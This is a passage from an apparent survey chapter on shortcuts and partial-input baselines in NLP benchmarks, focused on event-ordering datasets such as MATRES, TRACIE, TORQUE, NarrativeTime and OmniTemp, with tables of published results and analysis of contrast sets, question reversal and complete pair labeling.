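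The classifier succeeded because the crowd workers wrote sentences for each label in predictable ways. They often wrote contradictions with words like "nobody" or "sleeping", since sleeping rules out almost any other activity. They made sentences neutral by adding a purpose, which also made them longer. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. Their example of an entailment was "There are animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" were among the words most typical of that label.

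Most event-ordering benchmarks use existing news articles, so their annotators could not leave such clues in the text, but they could still introduce patterns through their choice of event pairs and labels.

In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on only the hypotheses of ten datasets. The table gives accuracy in percent on the test sets, except that the first two scores for MultiNLI are from development data.

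| Dataset | Items | Majority baseline | Hypothesis only | Best reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 550,000 | 34.3 | 69.0 | 89.3 |
| MultiNLI | 425,000 | 35.5 | 55.5 | 80.6 |
| SPR | 150,000 | 65.4 | 86.6 | 80.6 |
| FN+ | 150,000 | 57.5 | 61.1 | 80.5 |
| JOCI | 30,000 | 57.3 | 62.6 | – |
| SciTail | 25,000 | 60.0 | 66.6 | 77.3 |
| SICK | 10,000 | 56.9 | 56.9 | 84.6 |
| MPE | 10,000 | 42.4 | 42.4 | 56.3 |
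| ADD-1 | 5,000 | 85.3 | 85.3 | 92.2 |
| DPR | 3,400 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 49.5 |

The network beat the majority baseline on the six largest datasets and exactly matched it on the four smallest, where it gave every item the same label. Poliak and colleagues found no clear link between the results and how people had built the datasets. The network may instead have had too few examples to learn from in the small datasets, so a tie with the majority baseline is weak evidence that a small dataset has no shortcuts.

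On SPR, the network did better without the premise than any earlier system had done with it. One of the hypotheses in that dataset is "The judge was aware of the dismissing", which most people would guess to be true. Poliak and colleagues point out that success without the premise can come from knowledge of the world as well as from accidents in the data, and the score doesn't separate the two.

### Questions that need only one sentence or paragraph

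Two studies of reading comprehension are more relevant to the problem of local event pairs because they examined how much of a text a model has to read.

Min, Zhong and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient and Robust Question Answering from Minimal Context over Documents*, examined 50 questions from SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. They found that 49 could be answered from the paragraph, and 45 of those (92 percent) from a single sentence. Because the sample is so small, the true share could be from about 80 to 97 percent.

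They then trained a model on only the sentence that contained the answer. Its F1, which measures word overlap between the model's answer and the expected one, was 85.1, compared with 83.1 for the same kind of model given the full paragraph. But supplying the right sentence does part of the task for the model. When software had to choose the sentences, F1 was 79.2 or 80.6, depending on the selection method. Most SQuAD questions still require very little context, but the first comparison understates how useful the missing context is.

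Crowd workers wrote HotpotQA's questions to require facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs, whereas SQuAD's questions did not have to involve more than one sentence. In the standard version of HotpotQA, a model receives the two relevant paragraphs and eight irrelevant ones. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) built a model that reads each paragraph separately and so cannot combine facts from two of them. It scored 67.1 F1, while the best system on the public leaderboard at the time scored 69.8.

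One question asks for the former name of the animal that a certain nature reserve protects. A reader should first find out that the reserve protects bonobos and then look up their former name. But only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, so a model can take the name from that paragraph and ignore the reserve.

People can also answer many questions with part of the input missing. On 200 questions that link two paragraphs through a shared person or thing, graduate students scored 87.4 with all ten paragraphs and 82.1 when one of the two supposedly necessary paragraphs was removed. The researchers judged that only 27 of 100 such questions required both paragraphs. Another 35 were easy because the irrelevant paragraphs offered no other plausible answer. A question's difficulty therefore depends partly on which irrelevant paragraphs the benchmark's makers include with it.

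The single-paragraph model did much worse when it had to search all of Wikipedia. Its F1 fell to about 38, and the best system's lead over it grew from 3 points to 10. Much of that drop came from the search, which often missed the right paragraphs. When the researchers added the right paragraphs to 500 others, the model's F1 reached 53.

The shortcut failed on some HotpotQA questions, including ones about the order of events. On questions such as which of two writers was born first, the single-paragraph model did little better than chance, because neither paragraph contains both dates. The Halmouth item is similar, since the months of the wage cut and the strike are in two non-adjacent sentences.

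### Answer options and positions

A model can sometimes do well on a benchmark without reading the documents. Each question in WikiHop comes with a collection of documents and a list of possible answers. In *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, Chen and Durrett (2019) trained a model on only the questions and answer options. It answered 59.7 percent of the questions correctly, while three published systems that read the documents scored between 56.0 and 64.8 percent. The options often reveal the answer. For example, if a question is about someone's employer and only one option is an organization, the model can choose that one.

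In a multiple-choice version of HotpotQA with ten options, a model without the documents scored 68.0 percent, close to the 68.8 and 70.0 percent scored by two models with them. The wrong options were random names from the documents. Better ones might have made the test harder, but adding more random ones did not change the pattern.

This shortcut doesn't carry over directly to event ordering, where every pair of events usually has the same few answer options. A model given only these options can't beat the majority baseline.

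Makers of later datasets have used such baselines to check their work. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020) reports that a model limited to single steps scored 8.7 points lower on the new dataset than on HotpotQA. However, a model designed to combine steps also did worse on the answers there, so part of the drop may be because the questions are harder in general.

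A step's position can be as informative as answer options. Some recent benchmarks contain records of AI agents failing at a task and ask a model to find the decisive step in each failure. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tests rules that use only a step's position in the record. On τ-bench, one of these benchmarks, replaying the task verified a decisive step in only 11.1 percent of failures. In the other failures, the label follows a convention, usually marking the point where the agent gave up, so a rule that always picks the last step is almost always right. Position was almost useless for finding the decisive step in the verified failures.

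The same thing can happen in event ordering when annotators use a rule to label unclear pairs, as Naik and colleagues did with the order of mention.

### The two sentences and the whole document

Zhou, Richardson and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Reasoning on Implicit Events from Distant Supervision*, directly compared the effect of different contexts on MATRES, using only pairs labeled "before" or "after". They trained and tested models once with only the sentences that contain the two verbs and once with the document as well, which they shortened if it was too long. The models included T5-large, a general language model, and SymTime, a version of T5-large with extra training on the order and duration of events.

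| Model | Only the sentences with the verbs | Whole document |
|---|---|---|
| T5-large | 86.0 | 87.5 |
| SymTime | 87.3 | 89.6 |

Always answering "before" would score about 61 percent on the test pairs with these two labels. T5-large kept about 94 percent of its gain over that baseline when given only the sentences, and SymTime kept about 92 percent. The rest of the document helped with roughly 10 to 16 of the 693 pairs.

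Models can legitimately use verb tenses, dates and words like "after" to order events, and MATRES has only local pairs. The result means that a model can get a high score on MATRES while using almost no text beyond the sentences that contain the two events. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model can order pairs that require the rest of the article, such as most of those in the manual subset of TDDiscourse.

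The comparison could understate the value of the document in two ways. The models may have been poor at using long texts, as Fan and Strube's model was when it did worse with whole articles than with selected passages. Leaving out vague pairs also removes cases in which a later sentence might show that the order is undetermined.

### Event descriptions without the story

Zhou and colleagues went further and hid the whole text. Their own dataset, TRACIE, consists of short stories and statements about events the stories only imply. In one story, a boy named Tom gets braces and later has them removed. The model must decide whether Tom began avoiding certain foods before the removal, which most people could answer without the story.

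The table compares accuracy with and without the stories. PtnTime is T5-large with extra training on event order, and SymTime adds estimates of how long events last. Random guessing scores 50 percent.

| Model | With the story | Without the story |
|---|---|---|
| T5-large | 67.9 | 52.6 |
| PtnTime | 76.6 | 72.2 |
| SymTime | 78.9 | 75.3 |

Without TRACIE's stories, SymTime lost less than 4 points and kept 88 percent of its gain over guessing, while T5-large kept only 15 percent. The other two models' results show that many answers follow from general knowledge, which T5-large could not apply well enough. Testing only T5-large would therefore have wrongly suggested that TRACIE requires the stories. The researchers estimated that people could work out 65 percent of the answers from the statements alone and, by guessing the rest, score 82.5 percent.

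TRACIE partly tests common sense, such as knowing that people avoid some foods while they wear braces. But SymTime's score would be a misleading measure of how well it follows a story.

In TRACIE's original training data, a statement's use of "starts" or "ends" and "before" or "after" also helped to predict whether it was true. A rule based on only those words, with no knowledge of the events, scored 64.1 percent. When the researchers balanced the training data to remove this pattern, T5-large's score on the full task fell from 75.4 to 67.9 percent. The model had probably used the pattern, although balancing also made the training set smaller, which could account for some of the drop.

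### The event words alone

The strictest version of the test for MATRES would train a model on the two event words and nothing else. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Extracting or Guessing?*, do something similar for a different purpose. They train a model on full passages and then hide everything but the event words to see which order the model expects from those words alone. They also give it a blank input, which shows its preference for frequent labels. They then subtract part of both sets of probabilities from its ordinary answer:

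corrected answer = full text − β₁ × event words only − β₂ × blank input

The two weights, β₁ and β₂, are tuned on development data. In one example, a person sees a doctor and then gets sicker. An existing system answered that the visit came after the sickness, which is the usual order but not the one in the text.

Suppose a model gives "after" a probability of 0.6 and "before" 0.4 when it has the full text, but 0.9 and 0.1 when it has only the event words. If β₁ is 0.5 and β₂ is 0, the correction subtracts half of each event-only probability from the full-text one, which leaves 0.15 for "after" and 0.35 for "before". The model's answer therefore changes from "after" to "before", which is correct.

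This procedure measures a model's expectations, not how many MATRES pairs could be ordered from the event words alone. The model was trained on full passages, so a passage with nearly every word hidden is unlike its training data. A new model trained only on event words might learn patterns that this one did not need to learn. Still, the doctor example is not an isolated case. *Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?* (2023) reports that several kinds of language models did worse at ordering events when the text conflicted with expectations based on general knowledge.

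### Sentence position as extra information

Researchers can also add a simple clue, rather than remove information, and see how much it helps. *Discourse Information for Document-Level Temporal Dependency Parsing* (Niu, Ng and colleagues, 2023) does this with a corpus of 500 news articles in which each event has links to the events or dates that help a reader place it in time. The system has to find the right link and is scored only on that choice, not on whether one event came before the other.

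One of their models compared events two at a time, using the sentences that contain them. Adding each sentence's position in the article raised the model's score for links between events from 60.6 to 72.2. Position helped more than labels for each sentence's role in the article, such as reporting the main event, although those labels came from software that makes many mistakes.

The researchers trace part of the gain to a rule for annotators. If an event could be linked to several earlier events, annotators had to choose the one closest in time or, if that didn't settle it, the one closest in the text. A model that knows where events appear in the text can learn the second part of this rule. News articles also tend to follow a regular plan, so position is a useful clue to their structure.

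Adding position helped a second model much less, raising its score from 70.4 to 72.7. This model compared all the possible links for an event at once and learned links to dates at the same time. A better design could therefore supply most of the information that position gave the first model. Both models also had the text, so the experiment doesn't show how well a model would do with position alone.

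### What a high score does not prove

If a partial-input baseline does well, the dataset contains a shortcut or rewards outside knowledge. But the baseline is a separate model from the one being evaluated, which receives the full input and may still use the text.

Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI test set into easy items, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard items, which it got wrong. The best full model they tested, DIIN, scored 93.4 percent on the easy items and 72.7 percent on the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on clues in the hypothesis.

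The scores do not fully support that conclusion. Easy items make up 67 percent of the test and only 72 percent of DIIN's correct answers. A model that gave the same answers as the classifier would get every hard item wrong, but DIIN got almost three quarters of them right, so it must have used the premise often. It may also have used the shortcuts.

Subtracting one score from the other also hides how many items only one of the models gets right. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) recommends counting the items that only the full model gets right separately from those that only the partial-input model gets right. DIIN beat the classifier by 19.5 points overall. DIIN was right and the classifier wrong on about 24 percent of the test items, and the reverse was true on about 4 percent.

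Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether models ignore the premise. They chose 300 SNLI items that a simple model had labeled correctly, using either the hypothesis alone or counts of words and phrases. They then rewrote each premise to change the correct label and left the hypothesis unchanged. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would keep its old answer and be wrong.

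The full model, RoBERTa, was right on about 73 percent of the rewritten items, compared with 91 percent of the ordinary test, so it used the premise, but not perfectly. It did worst, at 42 percent, when the rewritten premise made a neutral hypothesis true. Some of these errors may come from shortcuts and some from edits that made the items harder.

Elazar and colleagues automated a similar test by replacing one part of an item with the same part of a randomly chosen item and checking whether the model's answer changed. Across ten datasets, they found that reliance on partial input depended mainly on the dataset. With more worked examples in its prompt, GPT-3 became more accurate but less sensitive to the replacement. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts edit event-ordering test items by hand in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*.

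### What a low score does not rule out

A partial-input baseline can find only shortcuts in the part of the input it receives. Suppose that in a dataset the answer is "before" when the two verbs have the same tense and "after" when their tenses differ, and that each verb is independently equally likely to have either of two tenses. A model that sees only one verb is right half the time, no better than guessing, but a rule that compares the tenses is always right, even though it ignores what the verbs mean.

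Feng and colleagues built artificial versions of SNLI on this principle and then found a milder case in the real data. A model given only the hypothesis got 70.1 percent of the items right. Adding the last noun of the premise raised accuracy to 74.6 percent, and the full model reached 88.3 percent. With the extra noun, the model solved 15 percent of the items that had looked hard because the hypothesis-only model got them wrong.

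In one of these items, the hypothesis is that a young boy is crying, and the last noun of the premise is "camera". A person couldn't infer from that word whether the boy is crying, but the model correctly answered "contradiction" because children near a camera were often smiling in the training data.

An event-ordering benchmark could contain a similar pattern that a test on the event words alone or on sentence positions alone would not reveal. For example, a reporting verb like "said" might usually come later in time than the event it reports, but only when it has a certain tense or comes second in the text. Researchers would have to test combinations of clues to find such a pattern, and they cannot test every combination.

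## Test items edited to break a shortcut

Partial-input baselines can show that a shortcut exists, but not whether a model that reads the whole text relies on it. To find out, researchers can edit a test item so that the shortcut gives the wrong answer, then test the model on the edited text.

In the Halmouth news item, the strike in May appears before the contract signing in June. A model that orders events by when they are mentioned gets this pair right. Suppose an editor changes the last sentence to "In March the two sides had signed a contract." The signing now happened first but still comes last in the text. A model that relies on the order of mention will still put the strike first, while one that uses the months or the verb tenses will change its answer.

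### Contrast sets

Gardner and colleagues edited test items from ten datasets, including MATRES. Experts, preferably the people who built the dataset, make small changes to a test item that usually change the correct answer. The rest of the wording stays the same, so any misleading clues in it remain. The experts do not look at a model's answers while editing, because that would tailor the test to one model's weaknesses. The edited versions of an item form its contrast set.

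Contrast consistency is the share of sets in which a model gets the original item and every edited version right. One of the published MATRES examples is about an astronaut, Colonel Collins, who "followed a normal progression once she was picked". The table shows how two shortcuts would do on it. The first is to assume events happened in the order the text mentions them, and the second is to assume people are picked for a job before they follow a career path in it, whatever the text says.

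| Version | What came first | Order of mention | Usual order |
|---|---|---|---|
| She followed a progression *once* she was picked (original) | picked | wrong | right |
| *Once* she was picked, she followed a progression | picked | right | right |
| She followed a progression *before* she was picked | followed | right | wrong |

Each shortcut gives the right answer on two of the three versions, so its accuracy is 67 percent but its consistency is zero. The edit in the second version changes the order in which the text mentions the events but not the order in which they happen.

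### Results on MATRES

Two annotators spent about 25 hours writing 401 edited versions of 239 test items, about 30 percent of the test set. They changed the order in which events appeared in the text in 49 percent of the edits, a verb's tense in 31 percent and a connective such as "once" in 24 percent, with some edits combining several changes. One tense edit changed a police chief's statement that people "were watching" a volleyball game to say that they "would be watching" it, which moved the watching from before the statement to after it.

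The researchers tested CogCompTime 2.0, a system by Ning, Subramanian and Roth. Its accuracy was 73.2 percent on the original test and 63.3 percent on the edited items, and its contrast consistency was 40.6 percent. The 9.9-point drop in accuracy is about three times its standard error if the items are independent, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. It was the third smallest drop among the ten datasets, which ranged from 4.6 to 25.7 points, but the datasets and models differ too much for a close comparison.

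The consistency score is much lower than the accuracy mostly because a set counts only if the system gets every item in it right. An average set has one original and about 1.7 edited versions. If the system's errors were spread at random, it would get all of them right in about 35 percent of sets, and the actual figure is slightly higher. A low consistency score therefore doesn't by itself show that a model uses a shortcut, and scores from sets of different sizes are not comparable.

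Accuracy was 66.5 percent on edits to the order of appearance, 61.8 percent on edits to tense and 60.0 percent on edits to connectives. The 6.5-point gap between the highest and lowest scores is only about one standard error, given roughly 200 edits to order of appearance and 100 to connectives, so the system may have handled all three kinds equally well. The score for order of appearance also combines edits that make the order of mention misleading with edits that make it correct, as in the second version of the astronaut sentence. Those cases would have to be scored separately to measure how far the system relied on the order of mention.

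Another of the ten datasets, DROP, has many questions about which of two events in a war happened first. Its question writers usually kept to the order of the paragraph. Gardner and colleagues changed the order of the events in the question or the passage, or changed their dates. In a sample of 100 edited DROP questions, the tested model had an F1 of 47.3 on the 25 with reordered events and 67.5 on the 38 that only needed an extra step of reasoning. The samples are small, but we would expect this result from a model that had learned to use the order of the paragraph.

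### Swapping the event words

Models can also learn which verbs usually come first. Wang and colleagues, who built the correction for what a model expects from the event words alone, tested this with an edited version of MATRES. Using a list of the 5,000 most frequent words, they replaced common event words with rare synonyms and rare ones with common synonyms, but kept the labels the same. The table gives micro-F1 for systems trained on the original wording.

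| System | Original words | Swapped words | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system (2021) | 82.3 | 76.7 | 5.6 |
| Best earlier system (2022) | 83.4 | 77.9 | 5.5 |
| Proposed method | 82.7 | 78.7 | 4.0 |
| Proposed method without the correction | 80.3 | 78.6 | 1.7 |

The best earlier system lost 5.5 points, and the proposed method lost 4.0. The proposed method finished 0.8 points ahead on the swapped words, a lead of only six or seven of the 818 test pairs.

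The last row casts doubt on the explanation for the method's better results. Its correction is supposed to reduce the influence of the event words, so it should help most when those words are unfamiliar. Instead, it added 2.4 points on the original words and 0.1 on the swapped ones. Two other parts of the method added more on the swapped words: marking each verb's tense (1.4 points) and training the model to be uncertain about vague pairs (1.2 points). The correction had a larger effect on macro-F1, raising it from 52.9 to 54.7 on the swapped words.

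Swapping the words lowered accuracy slightly on pairs of events and more when the systems had to put a whole list of events in order. The best earlier system got 44.7 percent of the lists exactly right with the original words and 28.0 percent with the swapped ones. The proposed method fell only from 48.2 to 43.5 percent.

A lower score after a word swap has at least two possible causes besides reliance on a shortcut. The model may understand rare words less well, or the synonym may change the meaning. In the Halmouth item, "slashed" could replace "cut" without changing the meaning, but if "hit" replaced "struck", the dockworkers would seem to have attacked the town. A swap also only removes a familiar clue, whereas a contrast set makes the clue point to the wrong answer, so a model that relied on the clue could still guess correctly after a swap.

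### Texts that contradict expectations

*Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?* avoids these problems by using existing test items without editing them. It considered replacing words, as others had done with people's names, but rejected this on the grounds that changing a verb would alter the meaning of the whole passage. Instead, it looked for items in which a common pattern leads to the wrong answer, which it calls knowledge conflicts.

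For each pattern, they computed a bias score from the training data:

bias(pattern, label) = training pairs with that pattern and label / training pairs with that pattern

A test item is a conflict if the bias score of its correct label is clearly lower than that label's share of all training pairs. For example, if "after" is the label of 35 percent of all training pairs but only 10 percent of those with a certain combination of tenses, a test item with those tenses and the label "after" is a conflict.

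*Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?* covers four kinds of pattern:

- **The two event words.** In one of the datasets, for example, arrests usually come after killings.
- **The order of mention.** The event that the text mentions first usually happened first.
- **The tenses of the two verbs.** In MATRES, a past participle such as "identified" followed by a base form such as "give" had the label "before" in 80 percent of cases.
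- **The grammatical link between the verbs**, for instance when one is in a clause that depends on the other.

The researchers compared conflicts with other items in MATRES, using a trained RoBERTa model and GPT-3.5 without special training. The table gives micro-F1.

| Pattern | RoBERTa, conflicts | RoBERTa, other items | GPT-3.5, conflicts | GPT-3.5, other items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event words | 59.7 | 75.7 | 54.7 | 56.8 |
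| Order of mention | 59.2 | 76.8 | 2.6 | 85.8 |
| Tense | 54.8 | 72.8 | 36.7 | 60.3 |
| Grammatical link | 58.5 | 70.0 | 28.6 | 57.7 |

Both models did worse on every kind of conflict. RoBERTa lost 12 to 18 points. GPT-3.5 lost only 2 points when the event words were misleading, but it failed almost completely when the order of mention was misleading.

The researchers conclude that GPT-3.5 used the positions of the events as a shortcut. Another possible explanation is that it answered "before" nearly every time. If a benchmark lists the events in each pair in the order the text mentions them, as MATRES generally does, both habits produce the same answers. GPT-3.5's macro-F1 on all the items was 19.7, and a program that always answered "before" would get about 17 if half the pairs had that label. Asking about the same pairs in the opposite order would distinguish the two explanations.

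*Are Large Language Models Temporally Grounded?* (2023) found a much weaker preference for chronological order. It compared the probabilities that language models assigned to the same events when the sentences were in that order and when they were not. The models assigned slightly higher probabilities to the chronological versions, but this difference disappeared when the text contained "before" or "after". Only 56 percent of the 3,333 event pairs examined appeared in the text in the order they happened, which may be why the models did not learn a strong preference.

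Selecting items also introduces a confound. The correct label of a conflict is by definition uncommon for its pattern, so conflicts contain more of the rarer labels, which models generally predict less accurately. A model that favored common labels would show part of the gap even if it made no use of tense or grammar.

Misleading patterns hurt scores much less on TORQUE, a benchmark with questions such as what happened after a given event. RoBERTa's F1 was 75.7 on all the questions and averaged 73.6 on the conflicts, although the share of questions it answered perfectly fell from 50.4 to 39.1 percent. GPT-3.5 scored higher on the conflicts (52.5) than on all the questions (45.5).

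The researchers also tried to make models less dependent on the patterns. They had a language model write stories in which events happen in an unusual order and added these to RoBERTa's training data. RoBERTa's average on the MATRES conflicts rose from 58.0 to 59.9, and its score on all items rose from 70.8 to 72.2. Giving GPT-3.5 examples of such stories that it had written itself raised its score on items with a misleading order of mention from 2.6 to 16.6, still far below its score on the other items.

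### The same question in reverse

Researchers can edit the question and leave the text unchanged. If a model answers yes to "Did the strike start before the signing?", it should answer no when "after" replaces "before". A model that answers yes to both contradicts itself but still gets one of the two questions right.

Kim and Hwang (2025), in *Counterfactual-Consistency Prompting for Relative Temporal Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested four models on TempEvalQA-Bi, which has 448 questions in 224 pairs. The models saw three worked examples and answered without intermediate reasoning. Kim and Hwang counted a pair as inconsistent if at least one answer was wrong, and inconsistency ranged from 20.1 percent for GPT-4o to 57.6 percent for the smaller Llama 3 model.

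The measure includes pairs in which both answers are wrong. In these pairs, the model has the events in the wrong order but does not contradict itself. The published figures are enough to separate them from pairs with exactly one right answer. If *a* is the accuracy on single questions and *b* the share of pairs with both answers right, the share with exactly one right is 2(*a* − *b*). The model gave the same answer twice in those pairs, since the correct answers to a pair are opposite.

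| Model | Single questions right | Both right | Same answer to both | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 65% | 42% | 46% | 12% |
| Llama 3 70B | 77% | 60% | 33% | 7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 63% | 31% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 80% | 13% | 7% |

Most of the inconsistency was real contradiction. Llama 3 8B contradicted itself on nearly half the pairs. It got both questions right for 42 percent of pairs, close to the 43 percent (0.654²) expected if its two answers were independent. A model that worked out the order before answering would get both right or both wrong, so the first two columns would be equal. A benchmark that asks about each pair only once cannot distinguish such a model from one that contradicts itself, and it gives Llama 3 8B a score 23 points higher than a benchmark that requires both answers to be right.

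The models also gave contradictory answers on TRACIE, the dataset of short stories with implied events. Inconsistency ranged from 27.0 percent for GPT-4o to 75.2 percent for Llama 3 8B. Unclear items cannot explain much of this, because Zhou and colleagues, who built TRACIE, answered 100 of its items themselves and were right on 98 percent after discussing their disagreements.

Kim and Hwang had the model write the reversed question, answer it, and then reconsider the original question in light of both. On TempEvalQA-Bi, this lowered inconsistency from 20.1 to 8.0 percent for GPT-4o and from 57.6 to 32.7 percent for Llama 3 8B. For Llama 3 8B, contradictions fell from 46 to 17 percent of pairs, but pairs with both answers wrong rose from 12 to 16 percent, as some answers agreed on the wrong order.

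*Temporal Token Matters* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found that replacing "before" with "after" in a question can produce inconsistent answers. It traced the answers to a small number of attention heads, the parts of a model that determine how much each word draws on the others. Some of the important heads focus on time words, and others on the markers that divide the prompt. Adjusting how strongly these heads attend to such words improved the models' performance. This would fit the contradictions in the table, since a model that gives too little weight to "before" or "after" has little basis for answering the two questions differently.

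The models that Kim and Hwang tested date from 2024, and later ones may do much better. In *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2026) tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on ordering events they already knew about. Performance fell quickly as the tasks became more complex, but it improved greatly when the models reasoned at length before answering. Newer models still vary in consistency. On the narratives of Sakhawat and colleagues, models contradicted themselves on between 0.3 and 37.6 percent of the pairs they had labeled in both directions.

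### Faulty edits and shortcuts that remain

A model can fail an edited item because the edit is bad. Gardner and colleagues checked for this on four of their datasets by having researchers answer items that others had edited. Human scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points, and the model's score fell further on each dataset. They did not run this check on MATRES, so some of the system's ten-point drop there could come from items that people would also find harder.

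The volleyball example shows how an edit can make a pair unsuitable for the benchmark even when the sentence sounds natural. "Were watching" reports a fact, but "would be watching" could be a prediction. MATRES annotators compare only events on the same time axis, so they might have left the edited pair out.

Automatic editing is riskier. *Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?* checked ten of the example texts that GPT-3.5 wrote for TORQUE and found that four were incomplete or did not fully contain the intended events. Reversing a question is safer because the passage stays the same, but it can test only whether a model's answers are consistent with each other, not whether the model responds to a change in the text.

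Passing an edited test is also limited evidence, because each edit targets only certain shortcuts. A simple program could pass the whole astronaut set by putting the event in a "once" clause first and the event in a "before" clause second. It would need no knowledge of astronauts or careers, and it would fail if a sentence used "by the time" or gave two dates instead. Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets can reveal that a model has not learned the task but cannot confirm that it has. Passing the astronaut set shows only that neither the order of mention nor the usual order of the events determined the model's answers there.

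## Scoring every event pair in a document

When annotators label every event pair in a document, nobody can make the benchmark easier by choosing which pairs to include. But such a benchmark is much harder to build and to answer, because annotators have to label thousands of pairs per article without losing track, and a model has to return just as many answers in a machine-readable format.

### From a timeline to every pair

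Rogers and colleagues built NarrativeTime by having annotators place events on a timeline instead of labeling pairs. An annotator reads the article and gives each event a numbered position, and a program then compares the positions to label every pair. On the Halmouth item, an annotator might put the wage cut at position 1, the strike at positions 2 to 4, the collapse and the explosion at 3, and the signing at 5. These five placements give all ten labels. For example, the wage cut comes before everything else, the strike includes the collapse and the explosion, and those two are simultaneous because they share a position.

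"Simultaneous" is a loose label here because annotators may give events the same position if they happened at roughly the same time or if their order doesn't matter to the story. An annotator who thinks the falling crane blew up the tank would give the two events different positions, and the label would become "before".

Annotators can leave an order open on the timeline by marking the start or end of an event as unknown, or by putting the event on a side branch. If the news item added that the company had changed its director some time before the strike, the change would go on a branch that joins the timeline at the strike, and its order relative to the wage cut would be vague. Events that were only planned or never happened go on the timeline as if they were real, whereas MATRES keeps them separate from real events.

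By the end of the project, an annotator needed 20 to 30 minutes for an average article. Rogers and colleagues then trained LongT5, a language model that can read long documents, on 30 of the 36 articles and tested it on the other six.

| System | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent label | 30% | 0.07 |
| Text order | 30% | 0.11 |
| LongT5, 114 million parameters | 44% | 0.29 |
| LongT5, 349 million parameters | 45% | 0.29 |
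| LongT5, 1.25 billion parameters | 47% | 0.31 |
| One annotator against the other | 73% | 0.57 |

The text-order baseline does badly because the documents are news articles, which often start with the latest development and then go back to earlier events. About 60 percent of the pairs are labeled "before" or "after", and the baseline gets 30 percent of all pairs right, so the order of mention is correct for only about half of the pairs with either label.

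Even the largest model is far below the human score, though it had only 30 articles to learn from. The human score of 0.57, which can be reproduced from the published table of the two annotators' labels for six articles, is itself lowered by one rare label. The annotators' F1 was 0.83 for "before" and "after", about 0.6 for "simultaneous" and the inclusion labels, 0.51 for "vague" and zero for "overlap", on which they never agreed. Only 0.2 percent of the links in the corpus are overlaps, but macro-F1 gives that label a seventh of the weight. Without it, the human score would be 0.67. The annotators also differed in how often they used "vague", which one gave to 8 percent of the links in the six articles and the other to 17 percent.

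### News summaries with every pair labeled

NarrativeTime uses seven labels and covers every event. OmniTemp, which Eirew and colleagues built for *Beyond Pairwise*, uses the simpler four-label MATRES scheme. It consists of 30 news summaries of about 500 words each. Three students labeled every pair of selected events in each summary. Each pair received the majority label, or "vague" if there was no majority. Agreement among the students was 0.72 (kappa), and when one of the researchers relabeled 50 random pairs, 46 matched.

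OmniTemp labels every pair among only the events that annotators selected as most important, which were 15 to 18 of about 60 in each summary. Of the average 116 pairs per summary, only 13 percent are labeled vague, compared with nearly half in TimeBank-Dense. Important events in a summary are probably easier to order than all the events in a full article, so a dataset can include pairs at every distance in the text and still leave out many hard cases.

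The paper also introduces a method for labeling a whole document with a language model that has no training for the task:

1. The model receives the document with its events marked and numbered, and a list of all the pairs.
2. It writes a short timeline in ordinary language and then gives a label for every pair.
3. The researchers repeat this five times and count how often each pair gets each label.
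4. An optimization program chooses the labels with the most support overall, on the condition that they don't contradict one another.

Suppose all five runs put the wage cut before the strike and the strike before the signing, but three of the five put the wage cut after the signing. A majority vote on each pair would produce a contradiction, so the program chooses the consistent order that keeps the most votes. Changing the label for the wage cut and the signing to "before" keeps 5 + 5 + 2 = 12 votes. Reversing either of the other labels instead keeps only 8, so the program puts the wage cut first.

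The table gives F1 with no credit for "vague". NT-6 is a version of NarrativeTime without the "overlap" label. The first two systems were trained on each benchmark, and the Bayesian one also uses a database of common-sense knowledge.

| System | MATRES (local) | TimeBank-Dense (local) | NT-6 (complete) | OmniTemp (complete) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained | 80.4 | 60.5 | 59.3 | 73.6 |
| Bayesian system, trained | 82.7 | 65.0 | 64.9 | 78.7 |
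| GPT-4o, one pair at a time | 56.6 | 42.8 | 49.3 | 67.2 |
| GPT-4o, all pairs at once | 59.0 | 37.7 | 48.4 | 62.3 |
| GPT-4o, timeline first | 58.4 | 39.1 | 52.2 | 68.5 |
| GPT-4o, five runs and a majority vote | 60.1 | 41.2 | 55.6 | 71.0 |
| GPT-4o, full method | 63.0 | 42.8 | 58.4 | 73.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1, one pair at a time | 70.3 | 50.8 | 57.9 | 78.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, full method | 66.4 | 49.0 | 64.1 | 79.2 |

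The choice of benchmark changes which method looks better. With DeepSeek-R1, asking about one pair at a time beats the full method on both local benchmarks, but the full method is 6 points ahead on NT-6 and slightly ahead on OmniTemp. Writing a timeline first does not improve GPT-4o's score on MATRES but adds 6 points on OmniTemp, so a researcher who tested only on MATRES might have dropped that step.

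Models without task-specific training also look much weaker on the older benchmarks. DeepSeek-R1 with the full method is 16 points behind the Bayesian system on MATRES but level with it on OmniTemp. Part of the reason is that OmniTemp has only about 2,400 training pairs, while MATRES has more than 10,000. Eirew and colleagues also suggest that, because MATRES and TimeBank-Dense often disagree about which pairs are vague or equal, a trained system can learn the habits of one set of annotators, which a prompted model cannot know. In *Large Temporal Models*, Homburger and Bar (2025) have since trained a language model to label all the pairs in a document at once, and they report the best results so far on both MATRES and OmniTemp.

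### Whether complete tests give lower scores

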